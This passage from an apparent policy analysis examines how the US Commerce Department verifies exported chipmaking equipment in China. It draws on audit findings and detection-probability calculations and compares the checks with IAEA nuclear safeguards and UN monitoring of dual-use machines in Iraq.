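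On the same day, BIS put 31 parties in China on the Unverified List, including YMTC, the country's main maker of flash memory, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31 Including YMTC to Unverified List, Sets New 60-Day Clock* (2022). The policy punishes companies for what their government does, presumably in the hope that chipmakers that depend on American tools will press the ministry to let the inspectors in.

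BIS carried out the threat against nine companies in Russia. The second deadline for parties already on the Unverified List passed in early December 2022, and ten days later BIS moved the nine to the Entity List, according to its *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022). BIS also moved one company in China that month, but for other reasons.

Access to China may have improved. BIS approved 62 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong in the fiscal year before the policy and 238 in the year that began a week before it. Other changes could also explain the increase. China ended its pandemic quarantine for travelers in January 2023, and BIS nearly tripled its Russia-related checks worldwide that year, from 174 to 502. Some of those checks were on trading companies in Hong Kong, which in 2003 did not require BIS to announce its visits. The increase in the combined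 total therefore shows little about access to fabs on the mainland.

### What the inspector general found

The yearly figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026).

| Fiscal year | Verifications in China and Hong Kong | Exports there, in millions | Exports for each verification |
|---|---|---|---|
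| 2020 | 84 | 1.57 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 84 | 2.07 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 62 | 2.02 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 238 | 1.91 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 174 | 1.79 | 10,300 |
| All five years | 642 | 9.35 | 14,600 |

Over the five years, BIS selected about 0.007 percent of American exports for end-use checks. This figure makes coverage look worse than it is because, as BIS said in its reply to the May audit, most American exports are goods that it does not regulate or has no reason to worry about, such as farm products. The share of licensed chipmaking equipment that an officer has seen would be more useful, but nobody has published it.

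The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications were still open in the case system months or years after BIS had approved them, and that BIS had never conducted 23 of these. The public version of the audit leaves out what the 23 shipments contained but gives their total value, $1.75 million. That is less than the average price of one of the ion implanter sets that Applied Materials sent to SMIC through South Korea, so the shipments probably did not include a complete new machine of that kind. They could easily have included parts and smaller instruments.

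Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialists had not submitted the results for approval. Under BIS guidance, they have ten days to submit a favorable result and five to submit an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had not put companies with unfavorable results on its watch list, and in five it had not opened an investigative lead. The case system cannot send reminders, so supervisors have to open each record to see whether it is overdue. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

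BIS accepted both recommendations, which called for closer monitoring of open checks, but it rejected the finding that it had not taken adequate action to enforce the controls. It said end-use checks were only one part of its enforcement. The inspector general agreed but replied that the checks were the primary means of verifying that buyers do not divert exported goods.

The May audit, on Russia and Belarus, found that most of the specialists interviewed did not know about or did not use the annual BIS document that sets priorities for choosing shipments to check. One searched transactions from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a risk assessment or recorded the analysis behind their choices. They worked through millions of lines of shipping data by hand in spreadsheets. The inspector general had already reported inconsistent selection methods in 2020.

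Follow-up was also slow. Of 94 Russia-related checks rated unverified, BIS had left the companies off the watch list in 15 cases, and in 19 more it added them only after the auditors asked. One addition took 706 days, during which a licensing officer searching the list would not have found the company.

BIS defended the program by noting that almost 20 percent of the Russia-related checks had ended badly, which in its view showed that they worked. But only 38 of the 676 checks, about 6 percent, found signs of a violation. Another 94 were unverified because the officer could not complete the visit. A failed visit is still useful information, especially if there is no company at the address. But specialists choose these shipments because they look suspicious, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often buyers cheat.

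The number of officers limits the number of checks. During the period of the Russia audit, BIS had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places around the world, plus two traveling agents. If it still had 11 officers in fiscal year 2025, they averaged nearly 150 checks each, or about three a week. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) shows that the annual number of checks rose from 1,033 in fiscal year 2013 to 1,509 in 2023, while the number of license applications grew slightly faster. GAO found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Congress has since provided money for more officers.

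The inspector general also asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it would have to check to keep the risk acceptably low. BIS refused, saying that the number depends on changing priorities and on officers' access, and that a fixed target would push staff to hurry through visits.

### The odds of finding a diverted machine

For a small group of machines, the chance that random checks miss every diversion is easy to calculate. Suppose the owners of N machines have diverted D of them, and inspectors visit n of the N at random. The inspectors find nothing only if every diverted machine falls outside their sample. The chance of this is (N − n)/N × (N − n − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with one factor for each diverted machine. The IAEA uses the same kind of reasoning to decide how much nuclear material its inspectors should measure.

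Chinese buyers acquired close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024, by the American Enterprise Institute's estimate. If they had diverted ten of these and inspectors visited 23, the chance of missing all ten would be 67/90 × 66/89 × … × 58/81, or a little over 4 percent. The inspectors would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They need many more visits when fewer machines have gone astray:

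| Diverted scanners among 90 | Random visits needed for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 23 |
| 5 | 40 |
| 2 | 70 |
| 1 | 86 |

The same calculation for American exports in general gives a very different answer. BIS approved 174 verifications for the 1,786,369 items that went to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. If ten of those shipments were diverted and BIS had chosen at random, the chance that it would check at least one of them was about 10 × 174/1,786,369, or 0.1 percent. BIS does not choose at random, but even if the specialists' judgment made a diverted shipment 100 times as likely to be chosen as an ordinary one, the chance would be only about 9 percent. It would also be about 9 percent if only one export in 100, including the diverted ones, was worth checking and BIS chose at random among those.

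Random checks work better for scanners because there are so few of them. If China has 350 immersion scanners, as @lithos_graphein estimates, and ten are not where they should be, 90 random visits would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. BIS approved about twice that many verifications for China and Hong Kong in 2024. Each visit would take longer than a visit to a trading company and need better-trained people, but the workload is feasible. However, BIS has no list of the machines and, for most of them, no authority to request a visit. Most came from ASML in the Netherlands, so they do not appear in American export records.

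These percentages rest on three assumptions, the first being that inspectors choose which machines to check at random. Random selection is right when inspectors know nothing about the buyers, and a fab cannot predict it. Going straight to a particular fab is better when BIS has good intelligence about it, but targeting based on poor information can be worse than chance, because a careful buyer will try to look like the customers that specialists ignore. A sensible program would reserve some visits for machines that nobody suspects.

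The calculation also assumes that the government admits the inspector and the fab shows the right machine. The October 2022 policy partly addresses this by treating a blocked visit as a reason for penalties. Advance notice does little to help a fab hide that it has sent a scanner to another city, because the fab could hardly bring it back and reinstall it in time. Notice matters much more for checking use, because a fab can run 28-nanometer wafers on the day of the visit and return to finer chips the next morning.

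The last assumption is that an inspector who visits a diverted machine will recognize the diversion. The inspector almost certainly will if the machine is missing, but may well not if the scanner is at its declared address and works for a listed company or prints finer layers than its owner admits. If the inspector recognizes a diverted machine only half the time, 23 visits to the 90 scanners give a 75 percent chance of catching at least one of ten diverted machines, instead of 95 percent. If the inspector recognizes one in ten, the chance falls to 23 percent. If only one scanner is diverted and the inspector is right half the time, visiting all 90 would still miss it half the time.

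Inspectors who make 23 random visits a year have about a one in four chance of discovering that one scanner among 90 is missing. If they drew a new sample every year, the chance would rise to about 77 percent after five years and 95 percent after ten. By then the scanner could have printed millions of wafer layers for its new owner. The risk of discovery might still deter a buyer from diverting a scanner if the penalty was large enough, and losing the manufacturer's service would be a serious penalty for most fabs.

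### Validated end users

BIS has also tried to shift more of the verification work to the fab. In June 2007 it created the validated end-user program, under which selected companies in China could receive certain controlled goods without a license for each sale. In return, each company had to describe its compliance system, keep records, certify that it would use the goods only at approved sites and for civilian purposes, and accept on-site reviews by US officials. A committee from several departments had to approve each company unanimously. Commerce expected the program to ease trade with well-known customers and free its staff to look more closely at unfamiliar ones.

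In October 2007, BIS approved the first five companies under the program. Three of them, Applied Materials' Chinese subsidiary, Hua Hong NEC and SMIC, could receive chipmaking equipment or materials. Thirteen years later BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, so approval did not guarantee that the government would keep the same view of a company over the life of its machines.

The design had some advantages over ordinary licenses. Under a license, the American exporter holds the legal authorization and has to pass the conditions on to its customer, and GAO's earlier study found that many customers never saw them in writing. A validated end user accepted its obligations directly. Commerce could limit the type of chips the company made with the equipment and require it to track customers' orders so that reviewers could check who was buying the chips. Commerce also planned to review each company's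 records every six months, using public data, intelligence assessments and American shipping records, to decide whether to send reviewers to the site. GAO described the on-site reviews as more comprehensive than ordinary end-use checks.

In 2008, however, GAO found that Commerce had started the program without securing China's agreement to the reviews. The Chinese government wanted any visits to take place under the 2004 understanding or a new agreement, and it asked the United States not to approve more companies until the two sides had settled the terms. Commerce also had not finished its procedures for a review, and in March 2008 its export control officer in Beijing told GAO that it was unclear how one would work. Commerce had requested only one on-site review, which the two governments had agreed to postpone.

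As a stopgap, Commerce asked the five companies to obtain End-User Statements from the Chinese ministry, which restored some of the paperwork the program was supposed to remove. Some suppliers preferred to keep using their licenses. By June 2008 only one of the three companies had received any chipmaking goods through the program, which accounted for about 6 percent of American exports of chipmaking equipment to China.

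GAO recommended that Commerce suspend the program until it had an agreement with China and written procedures for reviews. Commerce refused, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered every inspection related to export controls and that it would need to tailor each review to the company. GAO's position was stronger at the time, because the right to inspect was the main thing the United States received in exchange for giving up licenses, and Commerce had not yet been able to use it.

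The program nevertheless grew in importance after the controls of October 2022. By February 2025, two South Korean companies' memory fabs in China, Samsung's in Xi'an and SK hynix's in Wuxi, could receive any US-controlled item they needed to make their type of memory, except EUV equipment and its parts, according to a list published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The list also included Intel's site in Dalian and warehouses where Applied Materials and Lam Research kept parts for their Chinese customers. Each entry gave exact addresses, so the public could see where equipment could go, but not which machines had gone there.

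Exporters have needed licenses to supply Korean- and Taiwanese-owned fabs in China since the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revoked their authorizations in September 2025. BIS says it controls the capacity and technology level of those fabs. It called the earlier arrangement a Biden-era loophole, although the program dates from 2007 and only the broadest approvals came under Biden.

The change has mixed effects on verification. With licenses, BIS makes and records a decision each time a fab wants more equipment, which controls expansion better than an open-ended approval. The limits also give inspectors something specific to test, but they are useful only if they can be checked, and a fab's wafer output can't be seen from outside. BIS has also lost the fabs' commitments to keep records and accept reviews, unless it has written equivalent terms into the new licenses.

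### A video call in place of a visit

Remote inspection could let the 11 officers do more checks. An officer would call the fab by video and ask an employee to walk to the machine, show the serial number and perhaps open a panel or bring up a screen on the control console. A session might take an hour and require no travel, and a lithography specialist could join from anywhere. The audits of BIS's program report results only for physical visits, so video checks have to be judged by how a session would work.

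In the 62 weakest visits in GAO's old sample, a US agent rated the check favorable without seeing the item. Live video of the item would have been better evidence than a conversation in the importer's office. Video would also help with thin records, because BIS could save the recording and a supervisor could watch it before approving the rating.

In a video check, the person holding the camera works for the company under inspection. An officer who visits in person knows which city and building they are in, but one watching remotely knows only what the employee says and the camera shows, and one bay of scanners looks much like another. A fab could film a machine at another site, attach a copied serial plate to it, or alter the video with software. The location a phone reports is also easy to fake.

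The officer can make this harder by asking for an unbroken walk from the street to the machine, choosing the route during the call, and asking to see things that nobody could have prepared, such as the underside of a particular module. The fab may object for legitimate reasons, because cleanrooms contain customers' designs and the fab's own process settings, and a camera records far more than a visitor would remember.

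Video checks could still be useful even if they succeed less often than physical visits. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, if a video session were half as likely as a perfect physical visit to recognize a diverted scanner, inspectors would need 46 sessions instead of 23 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten diverted scanners among 90. Video would then be cheaper if a session cost less than half as much as a trip, which it surely would. But the calculation assumes that failures are independent. A fab that has worked out how to deceive inspectors over video will be able to do it every time, so if one owner has diverted all ten machines, extra sessions add almost nothing.

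Video checks would also need Beijing's permission, because the ministry's 2007 order covers interviews as well as investigations, and it would be hard to argue that a guided video tour is neither. Remote sessions therefore save travel time but probably don't shorten the wait for permission, and they reveal no more than a visit does about what the machine makes.

Video calls would be most useful between physical visits. Once an officer has visited a scanner, photographed its surroundings and recorded the serial numbers of its main modules, BIS can compare a later call with those records, and a fab would have to reproduce the whole room to deceive it. Calls could also help BIS decide where to send an officer next, since it would have good reason to visit a company that cannot show its machine on video.

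## How does the IAEA check that nuclear material has not been diverted?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organization in Vienna, starts from a list of the nuclear material in a country. A country that has accepted its full inspections must report all of its nuclear material and every later change, and inspectors check whether the reports are true. The agency calls this system safeguards. Nobody has given BIS a similar list of the machines in Chinese fabs, so it has to choose what to inspect from millions of shipping records. IAEA inspectors first went into the field in 1962, and in 2025 they worked in 191 countries.

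### The promise and the declarations

Safeguards are based mainly on the 1970 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA verify this. In return, the treaty recognizes their right to peaceful nuclear technology. It also allows suppliers to sell these countries specialized nuclear equipment only if the buyer has first agreed to safeguards on the nuclear material that goes through it.

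The IAEA's summary of its work in 2024 lists three kinds of safeguards agreement. That year, 182 countries had comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities. India, Israel and Pakistan have item-specific agreements, which cover only the items they name but can include equipment and whole facilities. The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, have voluntary offer agreements. Each state gives the agency a list of eligible facilities, and the agency chooses which to inspect.

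The template for a comprehensive agreement is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. It sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because of the last phrase, the agency does not have to prove that a country is building a bomb. It can raise the alarm if material is missing and the country cannot explain why. Under American export rules, by contrast, an inspector who finds a machine missing still has to learn where it went before BIS can say which rule the owner broke.

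A country must submit an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It also describes each facility's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of its important equipment, and how material moves through it. The agency uses this description to draw up an essential equipment list of the machines and structures that determine what the plant can do, and inspectors visit to check that the plant matches its description.

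After that, the country reports every change in its inventory within 30 days of the end of the month in which the change happened. It normally gives two weeks' notice before preparing a large consignment for export, so that inspectors can identify the material and seal the containers. Plants must keep their records for at least five years.

### How much is too much, and how soon

The drafters of the 1972 text did not define "significant quantities" or "timely". According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency left the definitions to a standing group of technical advisers, who worked on them for several years.

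A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which the agency can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. It allows for material lost in processing, so it differs from a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kilograms for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope.

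The advisers based timeliness on conversion time, the time a country would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. The estimate assumes that the country has already built the necessary plants and practiced with dummy components, and it excludes the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting a diversion |
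|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unused | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | One month |
| Plutonium in spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The IAEA (2025) still applies the one-month goal to highly enriched uranium. If plutonium or highly enriched uranium is already in metal form, the conversion time is less than a month, so a well-prepared country could finish the weapon parts before the next scheduled check. The goals are a compromise between what would be safe and how often inspectors can visit.

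### A balance that must close

The agency's basic method is bookkeeping. Each plant's operator divides it into material balance areas, zones in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. At least once a year or so, staff stop and measure what is there. They take the amount they measured last time, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the new measurement. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

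At most reactors the bookkeeping is simple because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count. Plants that handle powders, liquids or gases have to measure the material instead, and every measurement has some error. Material also sticks to pipes and filters, where staff can only estimate it. The measured amount almost never matches the records exactly, so the agency compares the difference with the expected error.

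Suppose a plant begins the year with 20 kilograms of plutonium, receives 800 and ships 790. It should have 30 kilograms left, but its staff find only 22. The missing 8 kilograms are one significant quantity. The agency's benchmark for the standard error of a plutonium balance at plants that reprocess spent fuel is 1 percent of the year's throughput. If this plant matches the benchmark, its standard error is also 8 kilograms, and a gap of that size would often appear even if no plutonium had been diverted.

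If the agency set its alarm so that a plant with no diversion would trigger it in only 5 percent of balances, the threshold would be 1.645 standard errors, or about 13 kilograms. A loss of 8 kilograms would then trigger the alarm only about 26 percent of the time. The loss would have to be about 26 kilograms, more than three significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering it.

At a plant that handles 100 kilograms a year with the same relative accuracy, the standard error is 1 kilogram and the alarm threshold would be 1.6 kilograms, so a loss of 8 kilograms would almost certainly trigger the alarm. Such a loss is harder to detect at larger plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and a 1 percent error on that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

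Closing the balance more often helps. If the 800-kilogram plant closed its balance every month, the standard error for each month would be about 0.7 kilograms, and a sudden loss of 8 kilograms would be obvious. A thief could instead take 0.7 kilograms a month, and each loss would look like ordinary error. But if the monthly errors were independent, they would partly cancel out, and the standard error for the whole year would be only 2.3 kilograms. The year's total loss would then trigger the alarm about 96 percent of the time. Real errors are often not independent, because a scale that reads slightly high in January will probably do so in June.

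An operator could also falsify its records, for example by overstating its shipments. Inspectors therefore weigh and test a random sample of items themselves. They choose the sample size with the same kind of calculation that gave 23 visits for 90 scanners.

### Seals, cameras and visits

IAEA inspectors measure an item once, then use seals and cameras to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has touched it since. Measuring everything again at each visit would take far too long. According to figures shown at an American Nuclear Society meeting in 2021, the agency had 212,814 significant quantities under safeguards and spent 13,612 days in the field in a year, or nearly 16 significant quantities for each day in the field.

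A seal shows whether somebody has opened a container, though it doesn't prevent them from doing so. A traditional seal is a small metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Inspectors photograph the random scratches inside the cap before attaching it, and technicians later compare the returned cap with the photographs. Newer seals use a loop of optical fiber or record the time of each opening electronically. The IAEA's cameras sit in tamper-indicating housings and sign their images digitally, so that a plant cannot substitute old footage without being detected. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

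The agency also puts seals on plant equipment that is critical to safeguards. At the time of the 2021 figures it was monitoring 137 facilities remotely, which reduces the number of trips.

For routine inspections, the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and it usually gives a week elsewhere. It may make some routine inspections without notice. Inspectors see the records and the points in the plant that the agency and the country agreed on beforehand. They may not operate anything themselves, and government officials may accompany them.

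The 1972 text also caps inspection days. A country's reactors can receive an average of at most 50 inspector-days each per year. The annual limit for a plutonium plant is 30 times the square root of the kilograms it holds or processes, whichever is greater, but never less than 450 inspector-days. The plant in the example, with a throughput of 800 kilograms, could receive about 850 inspector-days a year, 17 times the average limit for reactors.

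The IAEA uses short-notice random inspections because a plant can prepare for a visit it knows about. At some fuel factories, the operator enters each day's production and shipments in an electronic mailbox and can't change the entries afterward. Inspectors arrive at random, with little notice, and compare what they find with the latest entry. The operator has to declare honestly every day because inspectors might check any entry.

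Centrifuge plants raise a problem much closer to that of a chip fab. They enrich uranium for reactor fuel, but an operator could make bomb material with the same machines in the same place by rearranging the pipes or feeding the product through again. In the early 1980s the countries that owned the technology agreed with the IAEA on a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls, with access within two hours of a request. Inspectors can look for changes to the pipework without studying the machines' secret design.

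### Dust and pictures from orbit

Since the 1990s, inspectors have also used cotton wipes to collect traces of nuclear material. Handling the material releases particles a few thousandths of a millimeter across, which settle on floors, ducts and machines. Inspectors wipe a surface, seal the cloths in bags and send duplicate samples to laboratories that can measure the isotopes in single particles. Highly enriched uranium on a wipe from a plant that declared only reactor fuel would be hard to explain. Cleaning rarely removes every particle, so the evidence can last for years.

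In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. The isotopes in the inspectors' samples pointed to several operations over several years, which meant that North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. Particles in samples can also mislead inspectors, because second-hand equipment can bring contamination from a plant in another country.

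Satellite images help the agency decide where to look. Analysts compare pictures of a declared site with the plans the country submitted, and search for new buildings, power lines or unexplained traffic. A picture can show a new hall, but usually not what is running inside it.

### The Additional Protocol and reports on equipment

Balances and seals can show that declared material has stayed where it should be, but they cannot reveal a plant that the country never declared. In the early 1990s the agency discovered secret material and activities in countries with comprehensive agreements, most notably Iraq. Its board responded in 1997 by approving INFCIRC/540, the model for a second agreement called the Additional Protocol. By the end of 2024, 137 of the 182 countries with comprehensive agreements had an Additional Protocol in force.

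A country with an additional protocol describes to the IAEA every building on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and its fuel-cycle research, including research that involves no nuclear material. Inspectors may ask to enter these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. The country can limit what they see to protect commercial secrets, for instance by covering equipment or switching off screens, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came to investigate.

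The protocol also covers machinery. A country must describe the scale of work at each location that makes certain items, such as the rotor tubes of centrifuges. It must also report its exports of listed equipment and materials every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. The report must include the identity and quantity of the goods, the date, and where in the receiving country the buyer intends to use them. If the agency asks, the importing country must confirm what the exporter reported.

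These provisions are the closest that nuclear law comes to tracking exported machines, and they are much looser than the rules for material. An item that leaves on 1 January need not appear in a report until the end of May. Exporters need to report some goods only above a threshold, such as 30 tonnes of reactor-grade graphite to one country in a year. If the importer later moves a machine to another building, the protocol does not require it to report the move. The agency learns where a machine was meant to go and can ask about it, but it does not keep a running balance of machines like the one it keeps for plutonium.

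A similar system for scanners would be fairly easy to start. Even without China's agreement, the Netherlands and Japan could report the serial number and address of every immersion scanner their companies export. Only confirming the deliveries would require China's cooperation, and a refusal would itself be useful information.

### One evaluation for each country

The agency combines this evidence under its State-level concept. Analysts first identify every technically plausible way a country could acquire one significant quantity of weapons-usable metal, such as taking spent fuel from a declared store, separating the plutonium in a declared plant and making the metal at a secret site. They then set detection targets for each step and choose the inspections, wipes and images to meet them. The plan for a country with one research reactor is very different from the plan for one that enriches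 uranium.

The analysis is not supposed to involve judging the country's intentions. Some governments, notably Russia's, still worried that it would give the agency too much discretion. In a paper answering such concerns, the IAEA (2014) wrote that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that material accounting would remain central.

If a country has both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol, the agency can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, which it calls the broader conclusion. It reached this conclusion for 75 countries in 2024. For 61 others with protocols, it could confirm only that declared material remained in peaceful use, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared. A country that receives the broader conclusion can have fewer routine inspections at some plants, which gives it a practical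 reason to cooperate.

### Effort for each site

In 2025, IAEA inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals. The agency also ran nearly 1,400 cameras, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. These are the latest yearly figures, from a video the agency showed at a symposium in November 2026, as reported in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The 2024 summary puts the number of sites at a little over 1,300, including small users such as laboratories.

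Inspectors spent more than 14,000 calendar days at these sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 11 days per site and nearly five per verification.

| | IAEA safeguards | BIS end-use checks |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a year | Nearly 3,000 | 1,840 (fiscal year 2025) |
| What they cover | About 1,300 declared sites | Millions of exports, with no list of sites |
| Typical coverage | Just over two visits to each site a year | About 0.007 percent of exports |
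| Time for each visit | Nearly five days | Under two working days, at about three checks a week for each officer |

The averages cover a wide range, from perhaps one day for a laboratory to hundreds for a large plutonium plant. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to BIS, which does not need to follow most exports. Still, the two organizations' visit counts are of the same order of magnitude, and the IAEA learns much more from each visit because it knows in advance what should be there.

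The agency's regular budget for verification has been about €150 million a year, or a little over €100,000 per site. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* plans for zero nominal growth in the IAEA's overall budget, although the agency expects its safeguards work to keep growing.

Inspecting chip fabs would not require a budget that large. If 50 Chinese fabs had immersion scanners (a round number for illustration) and inspectors spent the IAEA's average of 11 days a year at each, they would spend about 550 days a year in the field. Six people could do this if each worked about 90 days on site. Money and staff are therefore not the main obstacle to inspecting scanners the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material.

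### What would work for scanners

Accounting would be easier for chipmaking machines than for plutonium because machines can be counted. If a fab started the year with 12 scanners, received three and sold one, it should have 14, and measurement error could not explain a count of 13. The IAEA's list of concealment methods would still apply, since it includes borrowing items from another site for the day of the inspection and replacing real items with dummies. With scanners, swapped modules and copied serial plates are more likely, so inspectors would need to check the main modules as well as the frame.

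The rules for ending safeguards on nuclear material would also be worth copying. The agency stops accounting for material inside a country when it has been consumed, diluted beyond use or become practically irrecoverable, but not when it has merely gone out of service. To address the trade in salvaged parts, a similar rule for scanners would require an owner that scrapped one to account for its light source, stages and lenses until it had destroyed them or another declared owner had taken them.

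Seals would be harder to use on a scanner. A container of plutonium can stay shut for years, but engineers open a working scanner for maintenance, which would soon break any seal on its panels. A seal between the frame and the floor might last longer. A fab would probably be more willing to accept a camera at the doors that a scanner could fit through than one inside the cleanroom.

Governments would also have to decide how many diverted scanners matter and how quickly they need to detect a diversion. The nuclear goals are strict because a single bomb is a catastrophe and a late discovery may be useless. A diverted scanner does its damage gradually, as it processes wafers, so finding it after six months would still prevent most of the harm. But a chipmaker could use a scanner to make finer chips without moving or reinstalling it, so there could be very little time to detect that.

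The IAEA's best tool for detecting misuse, testing for leftover particles, does not work for chipmaking equipment. Inspectors can find particles of bomb-grade uranium years after a centrifuge made it, but a scanner leaves no such residue when it prints 7-nanometer patterns. It uses the same light for coarser patterns, and the finished wafers leave the building.

The other big difference is that most countries consented to nuclear inspections, through a treaty that gave them something in return and under which their neighbors accepted the same duties. China has made no comparable promise about chipmaking machines, and even its nuclear agreement covers only facilities that it offers for inspection. The item-specific agreements may be a better model because they cover particular equipment and plants, not a country's whole industry. A supplier could make such an agreement a condition of new sales,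 but that would not bind the owners of scanners already in China.

Even a treaty does not guarantee access. A country can reject individual inspectors. When the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites in North Korea in 1993, the country refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation in July 2025 (IAEA, 2026), and the agency told its board that by June 2026 it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the sites attacked the year before (IAEA, 2026).

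## What happened when inspectors had to track machines?

Nuclear safeguards inspectors mostly account for uranium and plutonium. But international inspectors have twice had to track machines, in Iraq during the 1990s and in Iran under the 2015 nuclear agreement. In both countries, the owners could lawfully use the machines for some purposes but not others, as a Chinese fab can with an immersion scanner.

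### Tags and cameras in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council barred it from having nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or ballistic missiles that could fly more than 150 kilometers. The Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy these weapons, and gave the nuclear part of the work to the IAEA. UNMOVIC replaced UNSCOM in December 1999. UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) is the inspectors' own account of what both commissions did.

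Iraq's factories also held much equipment with ordinary uses. A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, and a flow-forming machine, which rolls metal into thin seamless tubes, can make parts for a permitted rocket or a banned one. Inspectors had some of these machines destroyed and left others in place under a monitoring plan, which the Council approved in October 1991 but Iraq did not accept until late 1993. UNSCOM told the Council that year about a dispute in which Iraq gave up some chemicals and equipment for destruction but kept refusing to let inspectors install cameras.

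Under the plan, Iraq declared its dual-use sites and equipment and updated the declarations every six months. Inspectors checked the declarations in baseline visits and tagged key machines, such as vacuum furnaces and flow-forming machines, so that later teams could tell whether the same machines were still there. Teams from a center in Baghdad, which had up to 100 staff by 1998, then returned to the sites, often without notice, and watched them from helicopters. The UN also installed 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological plants in 1995 to detect changes in how Iraq arranged and used the equipment, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000).

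The missile rules are the closest parallel to the rules for scanners. Iraq could keep its missile engineers, factories and machine tools as long as its missiles stayed within a range of 150 kilometers. A missile's range is hard to judge during design because engineers can change the fuel or payload later, so UNSCOM added limits that inspectors could check by measuring a missile or looking at its parts. In 1994 it capped the diameter of one missile at 600 millimeters. In 1997 it banned Iraq from using parts of the SA-2, an anti-aircraft missile, in missiles meant for targets on the ground. Iraq never formally agreed to these limits, but it produced no missile that broke them until the inspectors left.

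Inspectors could tag only the machines they knew about. In 1995 Hussein Kamel, the general who ran Iraq's military industries, defected, and Iraq then admitted hiding flow-forming machines, vacuum furnaces and other missile equipment. Two years later inspectors identified another 325 pieces of production equipment that Iraq had bought for its chemical weapons program and kept.

Inspectors sometimes knew where a machine was but not what Iraq had done with it. They first visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991 and found it suspicious, but their samples came back negative. Iraq admitted only in 1995 that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin there, after inspectors had pressed it with a foreign supplier's figures on its purchases of growth medium (food for bacteria).

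### Two reports for every import

New imports could also put the list out of date. In 1995 the UN Security Council decided to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian goods, which was likely to increase its trade in dual-use equipment too. The Council therefore set up a system of double reporting in Resolution 1051, adopted in March 1996. Governments had to notify a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit when a company in their territory intended to sell a listed item to Iraq, and to pass on anything they learned about attempts to evade the system. Iraq also had to report the same goods, so a sale that only one side reported would stand out. Inspectors checked goods at border crossings, customs offices and trading companies, and then verified how the buyer was using them.

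From 1996 to 1998, inspectors found no evidence that Iraq had tried to use a declared import in a banned weapons program. They did find several listed items that Iraqi factories had acquired outside the system. Iraq said the factories had bought them from private traders on the "local market".

After the inspectors left in December 1998, supplier governments kept sending their notices but Iraq stopped. Iraqi officials kept writing theirs, and handed over the backlog shortly before inspections resumed in late 2002. During those years Iraq also used a state trading company and private intermediaries to import at least 380 SA-2 engines for a missile program.

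Before 1991, supplier countries relied on export licenses and end-user certificates, in which the buyer states who will use the goods. UNMOVIC concluded that these measures had slowed Iraq's purchases but not stopped them. It considered controls by every supplier, notices of imports and exports, and visits to the user all necessary.

### A four-year gap

The inspectors withdrew on December 16, 1998, hours before American and British air strikes began. Three months later, a Security Council panel reported in Amorim's *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels* (1999) that the monitoring plans were no longer in operation. The panel thought that inspectors could restart monitoring but would have to re-establish their baselines. It accepted that some uncertainty is inevitable when inspectors try to prove that a whole country is hiding nothing.

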